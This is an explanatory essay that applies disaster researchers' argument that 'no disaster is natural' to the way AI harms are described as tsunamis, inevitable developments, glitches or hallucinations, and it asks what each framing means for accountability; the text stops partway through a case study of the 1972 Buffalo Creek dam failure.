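# Describing AI harms as natural hazards, and what that does to accountability

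## Why do disaster researchers say that no disaster is natural?

Disaster researchers study why earthquakes, floods, storms and industrial accidents do great damage in some places and little in others. Since the 1970s, many of them have held that no disaster is natural. They argue that an earthquake is a natural event, but the number of deaths depends on where people live, what they live in and what their governments did beforehand, and that the term "natural disaster" leaves out those decisions. The same complaint is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because executives, officials and journalists often describe its effects as a tsunami, an inevitable development or a malfunction that nobody caused. This is natural-hazard framing, which means describing a harm as if it came from nature, so that no person or organisation appears to have caused it. The slogan "no disaster is natural"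 covers more than one objection, and whether it applies to AI depends on which objection is meant.

### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). UNDRR defines a disaster as "a serious disruption of the functioning of a community or a society", in wording the General Assembly adopted in February 2017. The disruption occurs when a hazardous event interacts with conditions of exposure, vulnerability and capacity, and it leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. By this definition, an earthquake in an empty desert is not a disaster.

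A hazard is a process or thing that could cause harm. UNDRR's *Definition* of a hazard covers human activities as well as natural processes, and its examples include dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills. An AI system that gives dangerous advice would also fit. Exposure means the people and things within reach of the hazard. Vulnerability means the social, economic and institutional conditions that make exposed people likely to suffer harm and slow to recover from it. Two families on the same street are equally exposed to an earthquake, but if only one of them could afford steel in the columns of its house, the other is more vulnerable. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a UN guide, also applies "vulnerability" to buildings.

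Writers on disasters also switch between responsibility, blame, accountability and liability without distinguishing them. Suppose an apartment block collapses because its owner left out the steel. He is responsible because his decision contributed to the collapse and the building was his to look after. His neighbours blame him if they judge that he did wrong and hold it against him. He is accountable if he has a duty to explain his conduct to someone, such as a court or an inspectorate, who can judge it and impose consequences. He is liable if the law makes him compensate the survivors. Often one of these applies without another. Neighbours can blame the wrong man, an insurer can be liable for a collapse it had no part in, and a minister who cut the inspection budget can be responsible even if no one has the power to make him explain himself.

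### Haiti and Chile in 2010

On 12 January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 struck Haiti near the capital, Port-au-Prince. On 27 February an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck off the coast of Chile. The Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy, according to Lovett's *Nature* news article *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*. Each whole step in magnitude multiplies the energy by about 32.

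But far more people died in Haiti than in Chile. *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath*, from FIU's Extreme Events Institute, gives death tolls of 222,570 in Haiti and 562 in Chile, both taken from the international database EM-DAT. Chile lost far more property, about $33 billion compared with Haiti's $9 billion in 2015 dollars, presumably because its property was worth more.

Haiti's death toll is uncertain. A day after the earthquake, Haiti's president speculated that 30,000 to 50,000 people had died. On the first anniversary, the government set the official toll at 316,000 without explaining the figure, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. *Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll* (Daniell, Khazai and Wenzel, 2013) estimates a median of about 137,000 from building surveys, satellite images and burial figures. For Chile, the US Geological Survey (2010) counted at least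 523 deaths, close to the database's number. Even if only 30,000 people died in Haiti, that is more than fifty times as many as in Chile.

Building standards account for part of this. *Overview of the 2010 Haiti Earthquake* (DesRoches, Comerio and colleagues) describes Haiti's building code as outdated, rarely used and unenforced. The country had few seismologists and no contingency plan for earthquakes. An American engineer told Lovett that Chile's codes were comparable to California's and that Chile also had inspections. Wayman (2012) reported in *Chile's quake larger but less destructive than Haiti's* that a USGS geophysicist thought the stricter Chilean codes "probably saved thousands of lives".

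But these were also very different earthquakes. The rupture in Haiti began 13 km down, according to USGS's *M 7.0*, and about 25 km from a capital region of some three million people. The one in Chile began 22.9 km down, according to USGS's *M 8.8*, and ran mostly under the sea. Shaking weakens with distance in both directions, down as well as across. Giant earthquakes also put much of their extra energy into slow vibrations, while the vibrations that knock down walls are faster, at about one cycle per second. Five hundred times the energy never meant five hundred times the shaking at anyone's house. Stark (2010), in *Why Haiti Suffered More Than Chile*, went so far as to call population density, distance from the epicentre and the depth of the rupture the most important factors of all. (Density, it should be said, is a matter of exposure, and people decide where cities grow.)

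Local shaking in the Haiti and Chile earthquakes differed less than their magnitudes suggest, though the hazards were still not equal. USGS estimates that shaking peaked at intensity IX in Haiti and VIII in Chile, on a twelve-step scale of local effects. The Center for Engineering Strong Motion Data's *2010 February 27 06:34:14 UTC* lists a IX for the Chilean city of Concepción. The scale doesn't fully separate the hazard from the damage, because observers judge intensity partly by the damage they see.

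Haiti alone offers a cleaner comparison, since the buildings there all went through the same earthquake. DesRoches and colleagues found that nearly all the severe damage and collapses appeared to occur in buildings whose builders had not considered earthquakes. Most buildings that were designed for earthquakes and built well stayed up. Differences in the ground complicate the comparison somewhat, because peak shaking in the aftershocks was nearly twice as strong on the soft sediments under parts of the capital as on hard rock. Still, in *Damage to engineered structures during the 12 January 2010, Haiti (Léogâne) earthquake*, Paultre, Calais and colleagues (2013) also attributed the failure of so many engineered structures to missing standards and designs that ignored seismic forces. According to Daniell and colleagues, almost everyone who dies in earthquakes with more than 1,000 deaths and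 no tsunami, fire or landslide is killed in a collapsing building.

Poverty only partly explained who was vulnerable in Haiti's 2010 earthquake. Luxury hotels and the headquarters of the UN mission collapsed. In Cité Soleil, the biggest slum in Port-au-Prince, casualties were lower than the heavy damage would suggest, because people lived in single-storey houses with sheet-metal roofs, which are less deadly than concrete when they fall.

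The danger to Port-au-Prince was already known. Earthquakes destroyed the city in 1751 and 1770, after which, USGS notes, the local authorities required people to build in wood and forbade masonry. But at the 2003 census, 79 per cent of urban buildings had concrete-block walls. Chile's coast had 13 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more between 1973 and 2010, whereas the region around Port-au-Prince had felt only one above magnitude 4 since 1964. A country's vulnerability depends partly on how often the hazard has given it a reason to prepare.

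### From Lisbon to Guatemala

The idea that disasters are not natural is much older than disaster research. On 1 November 1755 an earthquake, a tsunami and fires destroyed most of Lisbon. Voltaire wrote a poem that used the deaths to argue against philosophers such as Leibniz, who had taught that God had made the best world possible. Rousseau replied in August 1756, in *Rousseau's Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*, that nature had not built twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys there. He argued that if the residents had lived further apart and in lighter houses, the losses would have been smaller, or perhaps there would have been none. He added that many people died because they stayed or turned back for clothes, papers or money.

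A passage in Rousseau's *Lettres sur divers sujets de philosophie, de morale et politique* comes close to the modern definition of a disaster. Voltaire would have preferred the earthquake to happen in a desert. Rousseau replied that earthquakes no doubt happen in deserts too, but we do not speak of them because they do no harm to the gentlemen of the cities. He asked whether nature should have to obey human laws, so that people could forbid an earthquake somewhere just by building a town there.

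Rousseau wanted to defend providence, so he attributed the deaths to human beings rather than God. But he named no landlord or magistrate as responsible for the tall houses, and the only individuals whose conduct he singled out were the dead who had gone back for their belongings. He even suggested that some of the people who died under the ruins had escaped worse misfortunes.

Two centuries later, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner turned this idea into a statistical argument in *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters*, a two-page article published in *Nature* in 1976. N. Ball had published *The Myth of the Natural Disaster* a year earlier, but later researchers treat the *Nature* article as the starting point. In February 1976 an earthquake in Guatemala had killed about 23,000 people, and the three researchers adopted a word Guatemalans used for it, "classquake". The poor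 had died in weak houses on bad land, while better neighbourhoods mostly stood. The argument, with its linking assumption written out, runs as follows.

1. Extreme physical events, such as earthquakes and violent storms, have not become more frequent.
2. Disasters have become more frequent.
3. A disaster takes both an extreme event and a population that is vulnerable to it.
4. Therefore people must have become more vulnerable.

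O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner admitted that their data were unreliable, which matters most for their claim that disasters had increased. Counts go up when governments, aid agencies and newspapers get better at recording disasters, even if nothing else changes. Even a real increase would not prove that people had become more vulnerable. If a coastal town doubles in size, the same storm reaches twice as many people, so exposure has grown, but vulnerability may not have. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that at least one of the two has grown. That may be enough for O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner's purpose, since people's decisions shape both.

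The assumption that extreme events are no more frequent has held up well for earthquakes. The Center for Engineering Strong Motion Data charts earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above since 1900 and finds little if any change in the rate at which they release energy. The assumption has held up poorly for weather. Climate change alters how often hazards occur and how intense they are, as PreventionWeb points out, so a rise in floods is no longer good evidence by itself that people have become more vulnerable. That hardly makes the floods natural, since people are changing the climate. The view that vulnerability matters doesn't depend on the historical trend, because the buildings that stayed up in Port-au-Prince are evidence for it.

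### Three claims in one slogan

People who say that no disaster is natural are usually making several claims at once. Chmutina and von Meding (2019), in *Language matters*, a paper for the UN's *Global Assessment Report*, argue that a society that keeps blaming nature for failures of development fails to hold to account those who create the risk. Their argument combines a causal claim that social conditions decide a disaster's toll, a moral claim that someone is answerable for it, and a linguistic claim that the word "natural" hides this, and each claim needs its own evidence.

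The evidence for the causal claim is good, provided that "decide" does not mean "decide alone". The depth of the earthquake, distance from it and soft ground all affected what happened in Haiti. But among buildings that shook equally hard, how people had built them made much of the difference between a house that was damaged and one that killed people.

Showing that human decisions helped cause a disaster does not establish that any particular person or institution is answerable for it. Rousseau, for example, fully accepted the causal claim but called nobody to account. DesRoches and colleagues trace Haiti's poverty back to its independence in 1804, after a revolt of enslaved people. France then forced the new state to pay a massive indemnity for lost property, other countries shunned it, and a long cycle of poverty and misgovernment followed. A mason who mixed weak concrete, a ministry that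 enforced no code and the nineteenth-century French state are all part of the causal explanation. Holding one of them answerable also requires establishing what that party knew, what it could have done, what it would have had to give up to do it, and who is entitled to demand an explanation. This gets harder the further back the causes lie, because a court can summon a contractor but not a long-dead king. Researchers have built models that trace vulnerability back to such root causes, but identifying a root cause does not settle who should answer for it.

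The linguistic claim is about the phrase's effect on readers and listeners, so it could be false even if the other two claims were true. People might say "natural disaster" every day and still know that a mayor took bribes from builders. DesRoches and colleagues, who are engineers, discuss building codes, concrete and poverty at length, and in the same article they mention the "other natural disasters" that had recently struck Haiti. The phrase did not stop them from seeing the causes, but it might more easily mislead someone who knows less about buildings.

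### How researchers use the phrase

In *A Dilemma of Language* (2019), Chmutina and von Meding studied how disaster researchers use the phrase "natural disaster". A search of the literature from 1976 to October 2018 returned more than 27,000 documents in one database and 29,000 in another, so they narrowed it to six journals in the field. They kept research articles that contained the phrase and dealt, explicitly or implicitly, with human vulnerability. They read the remaining 589 articles and sorted them by how they used the phrase.

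In 522 articles, the authors used the phrase "natural disaster" without seeming to consider what it implied, often alongside "social vulnerability". In 59, the authors clearly understood that disasters have social causes and used the phrase to indicate a natural trigger. In 13, they used it to criticise it. (These counts add up to more than 589 because some articles belong in more than one group.) Chmutina and von Meding observe that writers quite often use "disaster" throughout an article but "natural disaster" once, apparently by accident.

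The review cannot show how common the phrase "natural disaster" is among disaster researchers, because it sampled only articles that contained it. Chmutina and von Meding, who want the phrase dropped, also relied on their own judgement to decide whether a writer had used it thoughtlessly. They found no article that gave nature the dominant role in creating disaster risk, so the review does show that writers can use the phrase without holding that view. They take this as a sign of confusion, but it could equally be evidence against a strong form of the claim that the phrase misleads readers, at least when those readers are experts.

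Some people defend the phrase "natural disaster" because it separates floods and earthquakes from reactor accidents, collapsing buildings and wars. Chmutina and von Meding reply that disasters and conflicts often have the same root causes, which the division hides. Speakers can also mark the difference without calling the disaster natural, by using the UN's distinction between natural and technological hazards. Others defend the phrase because everyone understands it and scientists have to talk to the public. Critics reply that people understand different things by it, and that "disaster" alone would have worked as well in most of the 522 articles. The geographer Harold Brookfield warned in 1999 against attributing everything to people and forgetting geophysical change, but Chmutina and von Meding say they have never seen anyone argue for that.

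The UN has sided with the critics. Its disaster office promised in 2018 to stop using the phrase "natural disaster" in its communications, and PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* now states that disasters "result from human choices".

Critics of the phrase "natural disaster" have most trouble answering the defence that nobody has proved it does any harm. Chmutina and von Meding respond by describing how the harm would come about. If officials can present a flood as the work of unforeseen natural forces, or as an "act of God" (also a legal term), their carelessness or greed goes unnoticed, and they may even be praised for the rescue effort. The historian Greg Bankoff, whom they quote, wrote that it "suits some people" to explain disasters this way, because natural events are nobody's fault. This plausibly explains why a negligent official would use the phrase, but it does not establish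 that the public believes him. The 589 articles show what authors wrote, and finding out how the phrase affects readers would require experiments on readers.

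## Who describes AI as a natural force, and in what words?

To test how wording about AI affects readers, researchers first need to know what wording people use. Suppose a bank replaces its telephone helpline with a chatbot, and the chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice about her mortgage. A columnist might write that a wave of automation has hit the banks, which compares AI to a natural force. A minister might say that the change was inevitable. The bank might announce that a glitch occurred, which is agentless wording because it reports an event without naming who did it. The customer might say that the chatbot lied to her, which is personification because it describes the AI system as the actor who did the harm. All four may be sincere, but none mentions the bank's decision to close the helpline.

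The columnist and the minister are talking about the progress of AI in general. The bank and the customer are discussing a single wrong answer about a mortgage, for which "tsunami" would be an odd word.

### Waves and tsunamis

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In a podcast interview released on 24 February 2026, he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, "It's as if this tsunami is coming at us." He said people were explaining it away as "a trick of the light". Landymore objected in *Anthropic CEO Warns of “Tsunami” on Horizon* that if a tsunami is coming, Anthropic has a major hand in it.

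Amodei made the tsunami comparison while complaining that other people had failed to act. He said that there had been no appropriate realisation of the risks and that "there certainly hasn't been action". NDTV's *'An AI Tsunami Is Coming, And No One's Ready'* reports that he was disappointed with governments as well as the public. The previous August, Fortune (2025) had described him as a champion of regulation and of "responsible scaling policies", a company's own rules for keeping its models safe as they become more powerful, so the comparison was part of his case for rules. Landymore thought this hypocritical, because in the same week Anthropic abandoned a pledge not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, amid pressure from the Pentagon.

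*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in the same interview that power had become concentrated in a few AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", which he said he disliked. This phrase is less vivid than the tsunami but arguably matters more for accountability. Luck may well play a part in who ends up running a successful company, which was part of his point. But "by accident" leaves out the fact that investors chose to fund these companies and executives chose to expand them.

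Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used the same image at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Bove (2026), in *‘Wake up, AI is for real.’*, quotes her as saying that for people new to the workforce AI is "like a tsunami hitting the labor market". She cited IMF research that AI is likely to affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent worldwide, and that roughly half of the exposed workers stand to benefit. Then she asked, "Where are the guardrails?" She said her biggest worry was that companies would deploy AI as the market dictated, without regulation. Earlier that week, according to The Free Press Journal's *A Tsunami Is Hitting Labour Market With AI* (2026), she had called for investment in skills.

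The title of the 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman, now chief executive of Microsoft AI, suggests something that readers can only wait for. But *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) quotes a passage in which Suleyman says the goal should be technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms "for maintaining societal control of AI". He followed the book with an essay called *Containment for AI*.

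Some people use the image without calling for action. Noonan, in *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami*, a newspaper column of February 2026, pictured people on a beach who see the wave and think "We can't stop it". She proposed no policy and ended by wondering whether there was any high ground to run to. But she also criticized the companies, writing that AI chief executives are good at "the warning that offloads responsibility" and asking whether they mainly wanted to help humanity or to win. Elon Musk used the image to play down the importance of his overhaul of the US government. According to a book cited in The Irish Times' *Yes, AI could steal your job*, he compared the overhaul to cleaning a beach and asked how much that mattered with "a thousand-foot tsunami about to hit".

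A listener therefore can't tell from the image alone whether the speaker is asking for regulation, training, resignation or nothing at all. The image does convey speed and size, and that AI will affect many people who never chose it. It is even partly accurate for a graduate looking for her first job, who has about as much influence over a large company's hiring policy as over the sea. But companies decide when to release a model and whether to stop hiring graduates, and the image obscures this by comparing the results to a tsunami, which nobody controls. Naming a company doesn't always make its role clearer. Angelo writes that Anthropic is "part of the seismic shift" that produced the wave, which describes the company itself as a natural force.

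### "Too powerful to stop"

Matt Shumer, an AI executive and investor, wrote in February 2026 that the people building AI "believe it's too powerful to stop and too important to abandon". He added that he did not know whether this was wisdom or rationalisation. Noonan quotes the passage in her column. Unlike her tsunami metaphor, it plainly describes AI as something people are building, though Shumer reports that they don't think they could do otherwise.

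A claim that AI is inevitable can credit people with creating it and still leave nobody to question. In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that after thousands of years of discovery "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into computer chips that can run AI. Pérez-Urbina reads this as presenting AI as the natural end point of human history. The "we" is humanity, so the sentence attributes AI to thousands of years of collective work rather than to recent decisions by particular companies.

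Governments use similar language. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force, and all concluded that uncertainty about its future required leadership and policy. A government that calls AI inevitable is therefore not necessarily excusing itself from acting, but it may be avoiding the question of whether the country wants the technology.

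Talk of inevitability does draw attention to real pressures, and people can describe those pressures without denying their own responsibility. Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, did so in May 2026, when Pope Leo issued an encyclical on AI. Olah said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressure that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked outsiders to tell the companies when they were failing. An inevitability claim goes further and treats the pressure as settling the outcome. (Whether AI development really is inevitable is a separate question from how often people say so.)

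People also describe AI errors as inevitable. Richards, Benn and Zilka begin their study of AI harms, *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), by stating that, with so much AI in use, "failure is inevitable". They mean this as a reason to look harder at what companies do after a failure, whereas a company using the same words in a press release would probably have a different purpose.

### Glitches and hallucinations

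"Hallucination" is the usual word for a chatbot's confident false statement. VentureBeat quoted Altman in 2023 as saying that he tried to caution people most about the "hallucinations problem", in which the model states invented things as if they were facts. This was useful advice to users, but it attributes the false statements to the model and doesn't mention the company that released it.

The term "hallucination" comes from psychology and partly personifies AI. Critics cited in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) object that it may suggest that a model has experiences and perceives things. But people who hallucinate are ill, and we don't usually blame them for it or look for someone who made them do it. In that respect "hallucination" works like "glitch", because both words describe a misfortune that nobody caused.

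Johnson, in *The Inevitability Machine*, a newsletter about technology and society, makes the strongest case against both words. A language model produces plausible next words every time, whether or not the result is true. When Google's chatbot Bard said that Pete Buttigieg had been elected president in 2020, it was working the same way as when it gives a correct answer. Likewise, an image generator that draws leaders as men is reproducing patterns in the data its developers chose. Johnson argues that calling these outputs glitches treats a predictable property of a product as a lapse by the machine, when somebody decided to release that product where errors would matter.

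Johnson is right about the decision to release but goes too far in denying that these are malfunctions. A kettle with a broken thermostat obeys the laws of physics but is still broken. Similarly, a chatbot that invents a president has failed to do what its users want, even if the process that produced the answer was normal. "Malfunction" can also be the honest word on the day of an accident, when nobody yet knows whether the developer, the customer who configured the system or an employee who ignored a warning was at fault. It becomes less honest once the organisation has found out and keeps saying that an error occurred.

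Agentless wording conveys that something went wrong and implies that nobody intended it. It leaves out the facts an inspector or a court would ask about first: who built the system, who chose to use it for the task and who was supposed to check the results.

### Machines that lie and go rogue

Noonan wrote in her column that the phrase "rogue AI", meaning a system that acts outside human control or against human interests, had entered common speech. She also quoted the founder of a website where AI models communicate with one another, who called them a new "species". People who are not enthusiasts also describe AI as acting on its own. In an essay cited by The Irish Times, Mat Honan, the editor of *MIT Technology Review*, wrote of AI, "It's buying things while we sleep", and said it was telling children to kill themselves. Even Richards and colleagues, who are careful about responsibility,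 write that a Tesla in its "Autopilot" mode "failed to see a truck".

Describing a harm as a natural hazard implies that nobody did it, whereas saying "the chatbot lied" blames a computer program for doing something wrong. The two descriptions also invite different reactions. People flee a flood or build a wall against it, but they want a liar exposed and punished. No court can usefully punish a chatbot, so the anger has no suitable target unless someone asks who deployed the chatbot. Still, "the chatbot lied" records a wrong, which "an error occurred" does not.

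Describing AI as a person can hide a company's role as thoroughly as describing it as a tsunami. Hou and colleagues prepared two versions of each of several published articles about AI, one with human-like language and one without. In a passage about recommendation systems, the human-like version attributes the companies' influence to the systems themselves, which "power your everyday experiences on the Internet" and influence what people buy and watch. In the other version, "companies use them to strongly influence" those choices.

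But the same materials show that removing human-like words does not make it clear that a company is involved, so a writer still has to mention the company. In the human-like version of a passage about large language models, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". In the other version, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them", which removes the reference to thinking but still does not mention a company.

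*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that current law assigns responsibility to persons and organisations, not to tools. If lawmakers began to treat AI systems as human-like agents, responsibility might shift away from the organisations that design, deploy and govern those systems.

### What researchers have counted

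Research on AI metaphors has grown fast. The blog Making Science Public (2025) published a list of these metaphors in August 2024 and found little more than a year later that dozens of new papers had appeared and the metaphors had shifted. Most of these studies identify metaphors, and far fewer count how often each one occurs.

In the press, AI as a person seems to be a more prominent metaphor than AI as a natural force. Stanič's *The Metaphorical Conceptualisation of Artificial Intelligence* compares Italian journalism from 2025 with Italian texts from up to 2006. The older texts mostly treated AI as a tool or a space. By 2025 the central metaphor was AI as a person, most often someone to talk to, and AI as a natural force had appeared as a new metaphor. Nguyen's *Conceptual Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence and AI Development in The Guardian Newspaper*, first published in 2024, identifies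 over 100 metaphorical expressions for AI itself in 33 articles and sorts them into three groups: AI as a human being, as an animal and as a natural force. It also identifies about 40 expressions for the development of AI, which journalists described as a war, a race, a game, a conversation or a dance, but not as a natural force. All five of these metaphors imply participants, so a reader can at least ask who they are.

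Not all news coverage describes AI as a natural force. Mansyur and Jufri (2025), in *Conceptual operation strategies of artificial intelligence metaphors in Indonesian mass media*, examined ten Indonesian news articles from 2019 to 2024 and found AI described as a human-like thinking machine, a decision-making machine and a data-driven system. They argue that such metaphors can hide the institutions that control the data. They criticize even "data-driven system", the least human of the three, because it suggests that the output simply follows from the data and leaves out the people who selected them. Mansyur and Jufri chose the ten articles for their conceptual richness, so the study can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is.

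These results are also hard to combine. Stone (2026) complains in *Narrative Frames* that researchers define "frame" in conflicting ways and often invent new categories for each study. The same description may be counted as "natural force" in one study and "danger" in another. Stone proposes a common list of 49 frames for debates about AI policy, derived from 685 metaphors in an existing database and checked against 82 earlier studies. If other researchers adopt the list, later counts could be compared, but so far it doesn't show how often each frame is used.

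Companies do appear in AI news. Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* found in 2018 that most articles about AI in six British outlets took their cue from industry, which also supplied more sources than any other group. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, studied English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024 and identified six main narratives, including technology as business and "AI versus human". Companies are naturally central to business stories but are easy to leave out of stories about AI against humanity.

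*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The coverage was mostly cautious, but it was more positive when the only people discussing a product were its developers or vendors. The study provides little evidence about claims of inevitability, because the coders generally treated a benefit or cost in the same way whether the article presented it as possible or certain.

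Pérez-Urbina provides the most detailed count of the executives' own language, coding 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 sentence by sentence. The texts are by seven heads of AI companies and investment firms, two from each. Ten of the 14 (71 per cent) combine the promise of a nearly utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Some of those ten may call technology only the main driver, so the figure doesn't show how many claim inevitability. The sample also favours executives who write a lot, and it excludes interviews, such as the one in which Amodei used the tsunami metaphor.

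Pérez-Urbina found large differences between the writers. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, was among the most one-sided believers in technology. Suleyman's *Containment for AI* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* served as examples of a more tempered optimism, in particular because they challenge the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. Both executives have also used natural-force language, Suleyman in the title of *The Coming Wave* and Amodei in his warning of a tsunami. Evidently, the same person can use such language and still challenge claims of inevitability.

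No study appears to have counted whether people use natural-force language more often for particular AI failures or for AI progress and job losses. The examples suggest the latter. Georgieva was talking about the labour market, and Amodei, Suleyman, Noonan and Musk about AI's advance as a whole. Nerlich's (2024) survey of AI metaphors likewise found "tsunami" used for AI's impact, crashing into the shore of the labour market, while people more commonly described errors as chatbots "hallucinating" or "confabulating". But these are examples that somebody noticed, and striking images are easier to notice than dull ones. A newspaper could have called a hospital's software failure a "perfect storm" without any of these researchers recording it.

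The AI Incident Database collects news reports about harms involving AI, and could be used to count how often those reports use metaphors or agentless wording. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from it, but did not code for either. They recorded who had built the system, who had deployed it and whom it had harmed. Their main result was that incidents in which the responsible parties were identifiable did not lead to more accountability, which is a reason not to expect too much from better wording. Many incidents in which one large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses, while deepfakes by unknown makers produced the greatest demand for new laws. Since the database's editors began asking developers and deployers for responses, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have received one. This figure probably understates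 what companies did, because a private settlement would not count as a response, but it suggests that a company can be named in the news and still not explain itself.

### What the critics object to

The June 2026 Irish Times column makes the fullest case against the tsunami metaphor. The columnist, who admits to having used it too, argues that metaphors affect which responses seem reasonable. If AI is a tsunami, it makes sense to forecast where it will hit hardest and to compensate those whose livelihoods it sweeps away, but not to think that you have a say in how fast it comes or what companies may use it for. The metaphor also turns the heads of technology companies into "earnest weathermen" who expect thanks for the warning.

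The columnist replies that laws, customers, managers and the balance of power at work all shape what a technology does. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists now than there were then. At a Swedish mine, managers wanted a system to show where every worker was. The miners objected, and the supplier developed tags that show where people are but identify them only in emergencies.

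These are good examples of people deciding how to use a technology that already exists. They don't show that anyone can slow the development of AI models, which is what Noonan's people on the beach despaired of. The columnist is also a little unfair to tsunamis. As the disaster researchers would point out, the number of people who drown depends on who let builders put houses on the beach and whether anyone maintained the sirens. A listener who took the metaphor seriously could ask the same about AI, and Georgieva, with her guardrails and her investment in skills, more or less did. But the metaphor gives her no reason to ask who made the wave. (Nor is the alternative always better. The column's own headline says that AI could "steal your job", which makes the software a thief.)

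Other critics object to the warnings themselves. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and from laws against them. The evidence is mostly circumstantial. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By that September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warnings and praising its voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril concedes that the executives probably did not plan this together. Amodei told Kamath that "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest". Neither statement settles what the executives intend, which is harder to check than whether they support the rules a legislature proposes.

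An open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which called for a moratorium in March 2023, also drew a reply from researchers whose work it had cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". They issued their statement on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. According to the summary that accompanies DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, harms from AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The researchers wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers.

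The researchers cited in the letter criticized the personification of AI more than its description as a natural force. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. They objected that the letter steered the discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds". Their own sentence about harm describes people and corporations acting, which none of the four descriptions of the bank's chatbot does. It mentions those who deploy automated systems but not those who build them.

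## Does the argument hold when people make the hazard?

O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner argued in 1976 that a growing number of disasters meant people had become more vulnerable. Their argument depended on the assumption that earthquakes and storms had not become more frequent. It fails for AI because the equivalent assumption does not hold. Companies keep building new systems, making them more capable and selling them for new purposes. If newspapers report twice as many harmful chatbot answers this year as last year, people may have become more vulnerable to bad advice, but there may also be more chatbots.

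The causal claim still holds, because it doesn't depend on the trend. Suppose the bank's chatbot gives two customers the same bad mortgage advice. The one with savings and a sister who is a solicitor loses an afternoon, while the one with neither loses her house. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the disaster researchers' vocabulary to AI, dividing risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Its examples of what can make people vulnerable include ethnicity, economic conditions and education.

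The moral claim becomes stronger when people make the hazard. In Haiti, nobody has to answer for the part of the harm that came from a geological fault, whereas all of the harm at the bank came from people's decisions. A developer built the chatbot, the bank chose it and closed the helpline, and lawmakers decided how much protection borrowers would have. That doesn't mean any of them did wrong. Unlike an earthquake, a chatbot that answers most questions well at three in the morning is useful, and a company may have decent reasons for accepting some risk, but customers can ask what those reasons are.

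The practical advice to look past the hazard to the people it hits becomes weaker when people make the hazard. It is good advice about earthquakes partly because nobody can stop one. But a developer can correct, restrict or withdraw a chatbot, which may well be easier than teaching every borrower to recognise a wrong answer.

Writers on disasters have not settled where hazards of this kind belong. *At Risk*, a book on vulnerability, places technological hazards under the heading "Limits and assumptions". Other researchers specialise in technological disasters, meaning disasters whose hazard people made, such as dam failures and chemical leaks. Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025), in *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, give AI a category of its own, alongside natural, human-caused and technological disasters. They say that no AI-caused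 disaster has happened yet, but they list some alarming incidents, including a wrongful arrest in Detroit after police used facial recognition. Putting "AI-caused" next to "human-caused" suggests that the AI cases have no human cause, although it was police officers who made that arrest. (A footnote does allow that the developers' algorithms or data might be to blame.)

### The dam above Buffalo Creek

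At about 8 a.m. on 26 February 1972, a dam made of coal waste gave way above Buffalo Creek, in Logan County, West Virginia. It released 132 million gallons of black water into a valley whose floor averaged 400 feet wide. Over the next three hours the flood ran through 17 communities. According to e-WV, the state's online encyclopedia, it killed 125 people and left 4,000 of the valley's 5,000 residents homeless.

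The dam belonged to the Buffalo Mining Company, which the Pittston Company had bought in 1970. Pittston officials blamed the 3.7 inches of rain that had fallen in the previous three days and called the disaster "an act of God". West Virginia Archives and History's *Buffalo Creek* also quotes them as saying that the dam was "incapable of holding the water God poured into it". The Reverend Charles Crumm, a disabled miner from the area, told a citizens' commission, "I never saw God drive the first slate truck in the holler." People had built the dam, and the officials were in effect admitting that it could not hold three days of rain.

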